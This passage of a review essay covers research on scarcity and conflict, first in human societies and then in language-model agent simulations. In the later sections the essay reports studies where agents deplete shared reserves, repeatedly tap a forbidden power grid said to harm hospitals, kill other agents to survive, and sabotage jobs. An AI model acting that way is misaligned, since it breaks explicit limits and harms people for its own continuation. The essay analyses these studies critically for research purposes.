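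Buhaug and colleagues then repeated the calculation for civil conflicts only. They included all the main climate variables from each study and compared conflict with the weather one period earlier. The median effect was a 3.5 per cent increase in risk, and they couldn't rule out large effects in either direction. They doubt that such different studies share a single effect, so they don't offer 3.5 per cent as the true figure.

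Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied to their critics in *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses* (2014), accusing them of making statistical and coding errors, misclassifying studies and leaving out results that supported the original finding. After correcting for these, they again got a result consistent with their first. A later version by the same team, which Vanden Eynde and Vargas summarise, covered 55 studies and estimated the effects of higher temperatures at 2.4 per cent for violence between individuals and 11.3 per cent for conflict between groups.

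The two sides' results are easier to reconcile than their language suggests. Buhaug and colleagues studied civil conflict but not riots or fights between communities, which may respond more to drought. Their time lag also excluded violence in the same period as the bad weather, although including it raised the estimate only somewhat and left it indistinguishable from zero. Buhaug and colleagues also point out that, according to the original team's supplement, effects in different settings could range from about −8 to +40 per cent. An average increase is therefore compatible with less conflict in some places.

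### Violence in good years

Livestock raiding in northern Kenya is a well-known exception to the idea that people fight when resources are short. Raids are especially likely when pasture and water are plentiful and the animals are healthy, according to *Natural Resources and Conflict*, a meta-analysis that cites work by Witsenburg and Adano. A healthy herd is worth more to a thief. Wet periods also help raiders because dense vegetation hides them and rain washes away their tracks, as Xie, Hao and colleagues mention in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*.

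Drought may lead to raids as well. Vanden Eynde and Vargas describe a 2025 study of Ethiopia and Kenya by Jensen and colleagues, who found more cattle raids both when pasture was scarce and when it was abundant. A standard linear model could miss this pattern. If a district had six raids in a dry year, two in a normal year and six in a wet year, the best-fitting straight line would be flat, and a researcher might conclude that rain had no effect. The national data of Miguel and colleagues can't show whether drought leads to raids, because they count only conflicts that involve a government and leave out clashes between herders.

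Drought can also cause violence in places that have enough rain. In parts of Africa, farmers grow crops in the wet season and let herders graze animals on the same land in the dry season. McGuirk and Nunn, whose work Vanden Eynde and Vargas also review, found that drought in herding areas leads to conflict in neighbouring farming areas, mostly during the wet season, because herders who have run out of pasture arrive before the crops are harvested. This is one of the clearest large-scale examples of cooperation that works in normal years and breaks down in a shortage. A study that compared each district's violence only with its own rainfall would miss the role of drought in these conflicts.

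*Scarcity and Abundance Revisited*, by Mildner, Lauster and Wodni, reports that land in Darfur had not deteriorated just before the war there, which is often attributed to land degradation. It cites a researcher named Brown, who used satellite measurements of vegetation from 1981 to 2006, and reports that vegetation in Western Darfur had improved.

A broader review by Koubi, Spilker and colleagues (2014), *Do Natural Resources Matter for Interstate and Intrastate Armed Conflict?*, found rather weak support for the argument that scarcity causes conflict, and some evidence that abundance makes it more likely. The evidence on abundance mostly concerns oil, minerals and other nonrenewable resources, so it doesn't directly test what happens when pasture or water runs out.

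*Natural Resources and Conflict* analysed more than 900 estimates from 41 articles and found that both scarcity and abundance were associated with a higher probability of conflict. The results depended on the type of resource, how researchers measured it and whether they accounted for climate. Many older studies, for example, measured resource wealth by raw-material exports as a share of national income. A war that shrinks the rest of the economy raises that share, so a country can seem to become richer in resources because it is at war. When two economists measured the size of the resource stock instead, the connection with conflict disappeared.

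Even with better data, results differ by region. Denly, Findley and Hall (2022), in *Do Natural Resources Really Cause Civil Conflict?*, mapped many types of resources within countries on several continents. In their strongest test, resource wealth increased conflict only in Africa. In Latin America, it was associated with less conflict in every model they tried.

### What else could explain the link

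Poor countries are more likely to have both degraded land and civil wars, so the two could occur together even if neither caused the other. Theisen, whose work Mildner and colleagues review, found that land degradation did raise the risk of conflict but that economic factors mattered more. Comparing a country with itself in different years controls for lasting poverty. But also holding each year's income constant can hide a real effect. If drought leads to conflict only by making farmers poorer, dry years will be no more violent than other years with the same income, and drought will seem to have no effect. Hsiang and colleagues call this a "bad control" and exclude results that depend on it.

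State weakness can also make scarcity look more dangerous than it is, because a government with a poor army and bad roads may fail both to manage water and to stop a rebellion. But scarcity can itself weaken a state. According to research cited by Vanden Eynde and Vargas, abnormal Nile floods in historical Egypt damaged harvests and made taxes harder to collect, which destabilised the regime. A researcher who controlled for state strength would therefore also remove this part of scarcity's effect on conflict.

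A drought may cause violence hundreds of miles away if people flee there. *The Effects of Weather-Induced Migration on Sons of the Soil Riots* (2015) used bad weather in Indian migrants' home regions to isolate the effect of migration, and found that migration increased riots in the places where they settled. But another study, also in Vanden Eynde and Vargas's review, found that large floods and the displacement they caused prolonged existing conflicts without starting new ones.

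Food prices can spread a shortage even further, since a failed harvest in a major exporting country may make bread more expensive everywhere in the same year. The term θ(t) absorbs whatever all places share, so the standard model excludes much of this effect from β, even though the effect is a real consequence of scarcity. Two studies that Vanden Eynde and Vargas cite find more social unrest when food prices rise. As Ciccone points out, price changes tend to last much longer than rainfall shocks, so the theory that people fight because a shock is temporary doesn't apply to price changes in the same way.

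The reporting of violence can vary with the weather. If a drought brings journalists and aid workers to a district, they may report killings that would have gone unnoticed in a normal year. Heavy rain can reduce coverage by closing the roads to reporters as well as to fighters. The constant μ(i) corrects for a district that always gets little coverage, but not for coverage that changes with the rain. Results can also depend on which conflicts are counted. Mildner and colleagues describe a study that linked warmer years in Africa to civil wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths a year. When Buhaug included smaller conflicts, temperature was no longer a reliable predictor.

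Researchers also return to the same places. Wischnath and Buhaug (2014), in *On Climate Variability and Civil War in Asia*, suggest that results conflict partly because the correlation between climate variability and civil war may be fragile in sub-Saharan Africa since 1980, which is what such studies usually cover. Xie and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Adams and colleagues on what the field overlooks. Studies of violent regions can still validly compare those regions with themselves over time, but their results are a poor guide to places where people have dealt with droughts peacefully. Journals may also prefer studies that find a link, although Vanden Eynde and Vargas note that many published studies find none.

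### How large, in which direction and under what conditions

Recent reviews are more confident than those of 2014 that there is an effect. Vanden Eynde and Vargas call the link between extreme weather and violence one of the most robust findings in conflict research, though they acknowledge that other reviewers disagree. Xie and colleagues conclude that most experts and studies now agree that climate change raises the risk of conflict but usually isn't the most important cause. They quote a 2019 assessment of expert opinion by Mach and colleagues, which called the mechanisms "a key uncertainty".

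The average effect of a bad year appears modest. If a country has a 27 per cent chance of conflict, as the African countries in the 2004 study had on average, a 3.5 per cent increase brings it to about 28 per cent, and a 14 per cent increase, the highest of the estimates above, brings it to about 31 per cent. A change of this size would matter greatly across a continent, but it wouldn't let anyone predict which country will go to war. Since these figures combine heat with rain, they are only a rough guide to the effect of scarcity.

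Drought more often increases violence than reduces it, especially riots and fights between communities. The evidence that it affects full-scale civil war is weaker. But more rain can also lead to more violence, as the raids in wet years show. Xie and colleagues also note that rebels can feed themselves more easily when the land is productive. The effect of scarcity therefore depends on the kind of violence as well as the resource.

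Miguel and colleagues found no significant difference between richer and poorer countries or between more and less democratic ones. Later studies with local data find that conditions matter. According to Xie and colleagues, drought is more likely to lead to violence where people depend on farming, lack wells or irrigation, face ethnic discrimination, or have grievances that the state ignores. *The Moderating Effect of Democracy on Climate-Induced Social Conflict* examined crimes against disadvantaged castes and tribes in every Indian district from 2001 to 2014. It argues that such crimes can increase during drought, but that democratic competition can reverse this effect.

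Surveys reviewed by Xie and colleagues also suggest that people become less altruistic and more openly hostile to outsiders during droughts. Thai and Guatemalan farmers, by contrast, favoured their own group less during the yearly lean season before the harvest, possibly because a lean season is predictable and ends, while a drought may come without warning and last.

Xie and colleagues report that fighting tends to decrease for a while when a disaster harms the warring parties, but that rebels often step up their attacks when it weakens only the state. The temporary decrease may occur because the fighters have lost the means to fight, and it may end once they recover.

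## Language-model agents sharing a resource that runs short

Researchers can restart a group of language-model agents as often as they like and change only the resource, which they can't do with a real village in a drought. To see what a shortage does to such agents, we first need to know how they behave without one. In the first large experiment, most of them exhausted a plentiful resource.

### GovSim: collapse amid plenty

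*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tonnes, but a stock below 5 tonnes never recovers. The other two versions, about grazing sheep and polluting a river, use the same arithmetic.

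A full lake can sustain a catch of 50 tonnes a month, or 10 per agent, but a slightly larger catch soon empties it. If each agent takes 12 tonnes, the first catch leaves 40, which double to 80. The second leaves 20, which double to 40, and the agents take all of that in the third month.

The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never kept it going for the full year, and in their runs the resource lasted less than two months on average. All of these models are now far less capable than the systems in use.

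Every run of GovSim's main experiment used the same growth rule, so the experiment is neither a level comparison nor a shift test. The agents also had no fixed need, so the scarcity ratio doesn't apply. Their failures seem to come largely from poor reasoning. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. When the researchers told agents the largest harvest that every agent could take without shrinking the stock, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The researchers suggested testing a sudden fall in the resource in future work.

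In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of these results. They added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, all since surpassed by newer models, and found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning did better than general models of similar size. This study, too, compared models with each other rather than examining how they respond to scarcity.

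Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used a harder fishing game and eight newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two versions of Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3. These models are much more capable than the 2024 models but less capable than the strongest ones now in use. Each of the five agents needs 7 tonnes per round and drops out if its catch and savings don't cover this. In plenty, the lake can renew 50 tonnes per round and the group needs 35, a scarcity ratio of 0.7. Of 40 groups without the power to make binding rules, 29 still had at least one member at the end of round 12, and 21 of those had lost no one.

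In two other conditions, the lake's capacity shrank during the game until the ratio reached about 1.08 or 1.25. Only 2 of 40 groups lost no members in the milder decline, and every group lost at least one in the steeper decline. These figures understate how well the agents did, because the supply over the whole milder game only just matched their needs, so they had to save from the start, and fishing alone could not support all five in the steeper one. But even the smaller lake could renew 28 tonnes a round, enough for four agents, and only 8 of 40 groups in each condition had any members left at the end.

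Rehm's design is close to a shift test, because the same agents fish before and after the capacity falls. But the published results compare whole games with and without a decline, so they don't show how much each group changed its behaviour.

### The energy reserve

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reported the clearest evidence of where the failure begins. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each run, four copies of one model played households that both generate and use electricity. Each model completed ten runs of 24 rounds in each condition. The first two are light, inexpensive models, and all three are less capable than the best systems now in use.

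By day, each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus electricity, which it can store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, but it can cut this by up to 3 kWh. It uses its battery first and can then request electricity from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, the household buys the rest from the grid at a high price. The agents can't talk to each other or see what others took.

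A household that stores its whole surplus and switches nothing off normally needs 2.75 kWh from the reserve each night, so four such households need 11 kWh. The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts half full and renews by the logistic rule from the first section, although heavy use gradually reduces its capacity. Only the growth rate differed between the main conditions. The reserve could renew at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round, which gives scarcity ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Each run used fresh agents and kept one growth rate throughout, so this is a level comparison.

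The "reserve gap" measures how far the reserve is below half full, the level at which it renews fastest. It is the shortfall at the end of each night, as a fraction of that level, averaged over the run. A reserve that never falls below half full scores 0, and one that is always empty scores 1.

| Reserve gap at a scarcity ratio of | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
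| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Benchmark: a planner acting for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark: self-interested agents, δ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark: self-interested agents, δ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the reserve up to a ratio of 1 and depleted it above that. For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at 1.0. At 1.2, the reserve ran empty or almost empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents also depleted a reserve that renewed quickly when the researchers raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2, so slow renewal doesn't explain the depletion. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap at 1.2 from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't help the other two models.

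The agents could have avoided the collapse. At a ratio of 1.2, each household needed to use only about half a kilowatt-hour less a night. A benchmark plan computed under the same rules kept the reserve at least half full.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the collapse either. In the other benchmarks, each household cares only about its own electricity and values the next round δ times as much as the current one. Such households preserve the reserve when δ is 0.95 but drain it when δ is 0.90, because they then value electricity ten rounds away at only 35 per cent of electricity now, compared with 60 per cent at 0.95. The models' gaps match those of households with a δ of about 0.90 to 0.92, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the models to impatient optimisers.

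The benchmark for self-interested households is less certain than the one for the planner. The researchers accepted a solution once they could find no change of plan that would gain a household more than about 5 per cent. They considered only plans that stay the same throughout the run. The agents also didn't know how long the run would last, so an agent that expected it to end soon had a reason to use up the reserve.

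Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a poor grasp of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same result as discounting the future, and they don't claim that the models discount it. A fixed rule could also produce this result. If each household stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts, and requests whatever else it needs, the experiment's equations give gaps of about 0.36 and 0.58 at the two scarce ratios and none at the other two. These gaps almost exactly match Grok-4.3's results, so its agents may not have weighed the present against the future. The rule fits the other two models less well, since their gaps were smaller.

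At a ratio of 1.2, Grok's agents cut their use only after they had emptied the reserve, which took about 14 rounds. The empty reserve left them roughly 107 kWh short over the remaining rounds. They bought only 28 kWh from the grid in the whole run, so they must have met most of the remaining shortfall by switching things off, about 2 kWh per household per night. A quarter of that cut, made from the start, would have kept the reserve from running out.

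### What the instruction contributes

Each agent had instructions to protect its own "operational continuity" throughout the run. This meant meeting its essential demand, limiting both grid purchases and the electricity it switched off, and keeping its battery charged. The prompt also included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce its future capacity for everyone, but it contained no instruction to cooperate or to preserve the reserve.

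This instruction alone isn't enough to cause a collapse, because agents with the same prompt preserved the reserve at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0. But those conditions required no sacrifice. When the reserve can't meet demand, agents have to switch some power off now to keep power available for the whole run, but the prompt tells them to limit those shutoffs. An agent that followed the instruction one round at a time would therefore drain the reserve.

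The researchers tested only one prompt, so we can't separate the models' own tendencies from the effect of the instruction. They could separate the two by repeating the experiment with a neutral instruction and with an instruction to look after the group.

A related study suggests that the answer may differ between models. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Gemini and GPT also took part in the energy experiment. The instructions used either words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic" or words such as "collective" and "altruistic". In every game, Gemini's selfish and collective strategies differed less than the other models' did. For both Gemini and Claude, the two kinds of strategy were much more alike in the shared-resource game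 than in the other two.

A different instruction might therefore have done little to preserve the reserve when Gemini managed it. This is a guess, because writing a strategy in advance differs from acting round by round. The resource also started full in every game, so the study is neither a level comparison nor a shift test.

### People and GPT-4 after repeated losses

In the energy experiment, each shortage was present from the first round. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) instead removed resources partway through a game and compared people with GPT-4 agents. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far less capable than the models now in use.

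The players gathered apples from six trees. Apples grew back depending on how many were left on the tree, and a tree disappeared if someone took its last apple. A computer-controlled player harvested without restraint throughout. One, two or three times per game, the researchers removed each apple with a probability of 30, 50 or 70 per cent, sparing only trees already down to their last apple. Each group played all nine combinations in order of increasing severity, and some groups could communicate.

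The researchers scored resilience on four indicators: the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally players shared the harvest, and how long they waited between apples. They compared each indicator with a baseline from games without removals. If t₁ is the time before the first removal, t₂ the time from then until the worst point, and t₃ the time from there to the end, the score for one indicator is

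(t₁ + F × t₂ + R × t₃)/(t₁ + t₂ + t₃).

F and R are the indicator's average level relative to the baseline during the decline and the recovery. The paper defines them as integrals, but a group that matches the baseline scores 1 only if they are averages. Suppose the first removal comes at step 100 of 250, and the number of apples averages 60 per cent of the baseline until step 150 and 80 per cent after that. The score is then (100 + 30 + 80)/250 = 0.84.

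The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators, which gives extra weight to the lowest. A group that scores 1 on three indicators and 0.25 on the fourth gets 0.57 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.81.

Human groups kept high scores in all nine scenarios, and communication helped them only a little. GPT-4 groups that could not communicate did much worse as removals became more severe. Those that could communicate kept their scores fairly high in several intermediate scenarios, but still scored much lower when removals were both frequent and large. People tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while GPT-4 agents usually took it.

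The researchers then gave the human groups a game four times as long in which apples grew back more slowly. On average, about a quarter of the apples and 60 per cent of the trees remained, and every group that could communicate scored above 0.79. The researchers didn't run this version with GPT-4, whose groups had already exhausted the resource in the shorter game.

The same players went through each removal of trees, so the design resembles a shift test, but the score doesn't isolate the effect of the removals. The researchers used one baseline for every group, taken from the middle of the four types of group. This makes the groups comparable, but a group that always manages the trees badly scores low even if the removals don't change how it plays. This was probably true of GPT-4, which kept the resource going in only 1 of 15 GovSim runs even though those runs had no removals. Measuring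 the effect of the removals would require comparing each group with its own games without them, as the researchers did in earlier work.

The fixed order of scenarios makes it hard to separate the effect of harsher losses from that of experience. People might have stayed resilient partly because they had practised. They also saw the game on a screen, while GPT-4 read a text summary of its surroundings, so some of its failures may reflect a poor grasp of those surroundings rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

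### When the stakes change instead of the supply

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, an October 2026 study of six players trying to prevent a catastrophe, varied how much the group stood to lose rather than how much it had. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chosen because people might deploy them in large numbers, not because they were the most capable models. The researchers started new games at each of 11 levels of risk, so the study compares behavior across risk levels and doesn't test how a group responds when its risk changes.

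As the third section described, most of the models gave about 20 of their 40 units regardless of the risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also tested whether they would adjust if the prompt said only their own final payoff mattered.

| Average units given, with the selfish goal stated | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
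| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving a full share at high risk. Claude and Gemini went back to giving 20 units at a risk of just 10 per cent. At that risk, a player who gives nothing keeps 36 units on average even if the group misses its target, while one who gives 20 keeps at most 20. A strong dislike of risk could explain why Claude and Gemini gave 20, but not why Grok 4.20 gave away almost everything when there was nothing to prevent.

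Fixed rules could produce both this steady giving and the seemingly contrary result of the energy experiment, where agents exhausted what they shared. A model that always gives an equal share looks cooperative when the risk is high. One that always meets its own needs looks cooperative when the reserve is large but, unlike the first, fails in a shortage.

### More aggression where food was plentiful

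*TerraLingua* started twenty agents on a grid where they could gather food for energy, give energy to others or take it from them, and leave written notes. Groups with abundant food showed the most aggression, territorial conflict and displays of dominance. One agent took 20 units of energy from another and announced that it was asserting dominance in the area. These results seem to contradict the idea that scarcity makes agents treat one another worse. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small open model that is now well out of date.

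*TerraLingua* suggests that agents under less pressure to survive turned to defending territory instead of cooperating. But besides providing more food, the abundant condition spread it evenly instead of concentrating it in a few places, and let agents look back over 20 time steps instead of one. The agents also interacted more often, which gave them more opportunities for conflict.

Another condition combined scarce food with the longer memory, which makes it a fairer comparison with the abundant condition. Its populations lasted 755 steps on average, compared with 419 in the abundant condition and 1,671 in the main condition, which had scarce food and short memory. The longer memory may therefore account for much of the difference in survival between the abundant condition and the main one.

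Agents averaged 0.12 labelled instances of aggression each when food was scarce and they couldn't read one another's notes, compared with 0.093 when food was plentiful. Claude models assigned these labels from the agents' logs, and each condition had only five runs.

This study compared populations with different amounts of food, but no population went from abundance to scarcity. An experiment that cut the food supply partway through a run, and changed nothing else, would show whether agents that fight over territory when food is plentiful fight more or less when it becomes scarce.

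## Language-model agents whose survival or task is at risk

An agent that runs short of resources may harm someone outside its group or use a forbidden method. Researchers test this by giving language-model agents too little energy, or a task they can't finish safely, along with a harmful way to survive or finish the task.

### A shared battery and a forbidden grid

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) introduces a survival game called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of one language model try to last 13 turns, and each uses 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw between 0.5 and 5 units at a time from a shared battery that doesn't refill. They can also tap a city grid, which gives 10 units at a time and never runs out. The researchers tell the agents that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that tapping it harms people directly, and that doing so is forbidden.

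The researchers ran 11 models ten times at each of three resource levels. Each agent's own reserve and the shared battery both started at 30, 15 or 10 units. Every run began afresh, so the study compares resource levels rather than following agents from plenty into scarcity. The researchers calculated that an agent needs 12.5 units to last the game. Agents that start with 30 or 15 can survive without taking anything, and agents that start with 10 can all survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery.

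| Average violations per run, all four agents together | Start with 30 | Start with 15 | Start with 10 | Agents surviving (start with 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
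| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

How often agents tapped the grid depended far more on the model than on the resource level. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never tapped it, although more than half of their agents ran out of power at the lowest resource level. Four other models tapped it about 18 times or more per run, even when their agents started with more power than they could use.

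Very few of these violations were necessary. One tap more than covers an agent's shortfall, so a group whose agents start with 10 units each needs at most four taps per run, and the better-supplied groups need none. Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 31.3 taps per run.

Mohammadi and Yavari report that scarcity significantly changed the conduct of five models, the first four in the table and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. Their clearest example of scarcity eroding ethical behaviour is Qwen 2.5 72B, whose violations rose by nearly 60 per cent. However, much of that rise may have occurred because a smaller battery runs out sooner, leaving more turns for violations. In the logs they publish for this model, the agents drew on the battery until it was empty and then all tapped the grid. With 30 units, the battery ran out in turn 7, which left six turns for tapping and a maximum of 24 violations. With 10 units, tapping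 had begun by turn 5, which allowed nine turns and 36 violations. The average number of violations was 19.7 with 30 units and 31.3 with 10, or 82 and 87 per cent of those maximums.

If those runs are typical, Qwen's agents were about equally willing to tap the grid at both levels but started sooner when the battery was small. The agents that began with 30 units still had about 30 each when they turned to the grid, with only six turns left to cover. An agent that behaves like this has a rule such as "use the permitted source first, then the forbidden one", and the shortage only makes it reach the second step sooner.

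### Restraint, sharing and the limits of the game

The claim that all four agents could have survived at the lowest level may also be wrong. In the logs, an agent that started with 30 units had 29 when it made its first choice, so agents seem to lose a unit before each turn. In that case they lose 13 units by the last turn, not 12, and equal shares of the battery would leave all four half a unit short. The battery could then save at most three of them. Some of the deaths among the most law-abiding agents may therefore be due to the rules of the game, but these groups kept fewer than two members alive on average, so they also divided the battery badly.

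The agents shared almost no power. Seven of the eleven models never transferred any to another agent at any resource level, and the most generous, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 1.6 transfers per run when power was scarce. This is weaker evidence of selfishness than it seems, because well-supplied agents didn't need transfers. A transfer also required both agents to be at a discussion table, and moving there took a whole turn. The researchers had told each agent that its main goal was to survive and that it shouldn't get stuck in negotiation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents made no transfers, but at least one limited itself to 2 units from the battery to leave enough for the others, and the transfer count doesn't include that kind of restraint.

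The researchers sort the models into ethical, exploitative and context-dependent types, but the types overlap. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B is one of their two main examples of an ethical model and also one of the five that changed with scarcity. Qwen 2.5 72B is classed as both exploitative and context-dependent. One appendix treats GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini as the same model, although o4-mini committed about four times as many violations at the lowest level. The violation counts are therefore a better guide than the labels. All eleven models are also well behind those now in use, so we can't infer from the results how common this behaviour is today.

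Short messages changed the agents' conduct more than scarcity did. In a further experiment, an agent that tapped the grid received a message describing a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to put things right. Agents that shared power or met at the table received one describing satisfaction. At the lowest level, violations by Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 31.3 to 6.9 per run, and to 3.9, or about one tap per agent, when agents also kept a record of their guilt.

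Telling Qwen's agents in advance that they would feel guilty worked less well than the messages sent afterwards, with 20.8 violations per run. Some agents planned to tap the grid first and make amends later. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the advance warning worked almost as well as the messages (8.5 violations against 8.2), so the advantage of inducing guilt afterwards may not hold across models.

### Attacking another agent to stay alive

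The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) can kill one another, whereas the victims in DECIDE-SIM are people the agents never meet. The researchers adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The language-model agents spend energy whether they move or stay put, and die when they run out. The researchers described the rules and the available actions but gave the agents no goal, not even survival.

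In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

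In their summary, the researchers report attack rates above 80 per cent "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that figure. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 36 per cent to almost 100.

The test had no version with plenty of food, so it is neither a level comparison nor a shift test. In a separate simulation with up to 60 agents and food that grew back, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked, so extreme scarcity wasn't necessary for aggression. The test also had no sustaining benchmark, because with no food on the map, sharing could only change who died first. An attack at least gave one agent more time in case help arrived, and agents near ruin can have good reason to gamble. The test therefore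 shows that these models can kill when no cooperative plan would save both agents.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half its trials. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. A simpler reading is that, whatever the model believed about its situation, its behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers described it.

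Another of their experiments makes a general survival instinct less plausible. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that the poison was deadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed its neighbour in half of the scarcity trials, entered the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually gave its energy away, completed the task in only a third of trials. If a general survival instinct explained the killing, we would expect Gemini to avoid the poison too.

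*Survival Games*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, put language models in competition with humans for scarce resources. According to Mohammadi and Yavari, the models behaved very differently from one another, and prompts designed to manipulate them strongly affected them.

### Half the jobs, but still enough for everyone

Agents can also run short because they think too much. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small open models pay for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produce. The cost of a response is

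0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost 30 units of energy for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering easy, medium or hard exam questions, which serve as jobs. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down until another agent donates some.

The researchers compared two levels of job supply by running separate groups for 30 rounds with either 12 or 6 jobs per round, with five runs in each condition. They told agents in some groups to maximise their own energy, and agents in others to maximise the energy of the whole group.

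| | Self-interested, 12 jobs | Self-interested, 6 jobs | Group goal, 12 jobs | Group goal, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rounds active, three smaller models | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| Average rounds active, two larger models | 9.6 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 11.9 |
| Clashes over the same job, per run | 12.8 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 10.0 |

Halving the jobs shortened the larger models' lives somewhat but left the smaller ones about as secure as before. With a group goal, two of the smaller models went from a net energy loss to a net gain. Hansen and colleagues cautiously suggest that a shorter list made good jobs easier to find and so reduced the thinking needed.

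Another reason the cut did so little damage is that each of the five agents can attempt only one job per round, so six jobs are still enough for everyone. The scarcity ratio rose from 5/12 (about 0.42) to 5/6 (about 0.83), so demand never exceeded supply. The good jobs did become scarcer, since the number of hard ones fell from four to two, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. A cut to three jobs would have tested whether agents can cope when there are fewer jobs than agents.

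Cooperation largely survived this mild shortage. Agents with the group goal kept donating, mostly to revive others, while self-interested agents donated nothing at either level. Gemma4-E4B, one of the small models, never shut down when it was self-interested, but with the group goal it shut down in 40 per cent of runs with 12 jobs and 60 per cent with 6. The groups were giving much of their energy to larger models that used it faster than they could earn it back.

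In another experiment, with the usual 12 jobs, agents could use 10 units to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. One model did this four times in all, and only when told to maximise its own energy. But sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so it lost the chance to do a job, which was often worth far more than the 10 units. Players in the Namibian destruction game also had to give something up to harm others.

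### When the safe tool doesn't work

A working AI agent is more likely to run short of computing time or money than of food, and it stands to lose its assignment. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 979 scenarios from cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the uncontrolled spread of AI systems. In each scenario, a single agent has a task and two tools that can complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The researchers explain the harm the forbidden tool would cause. All the tools are simulated, so nobody is hurt.

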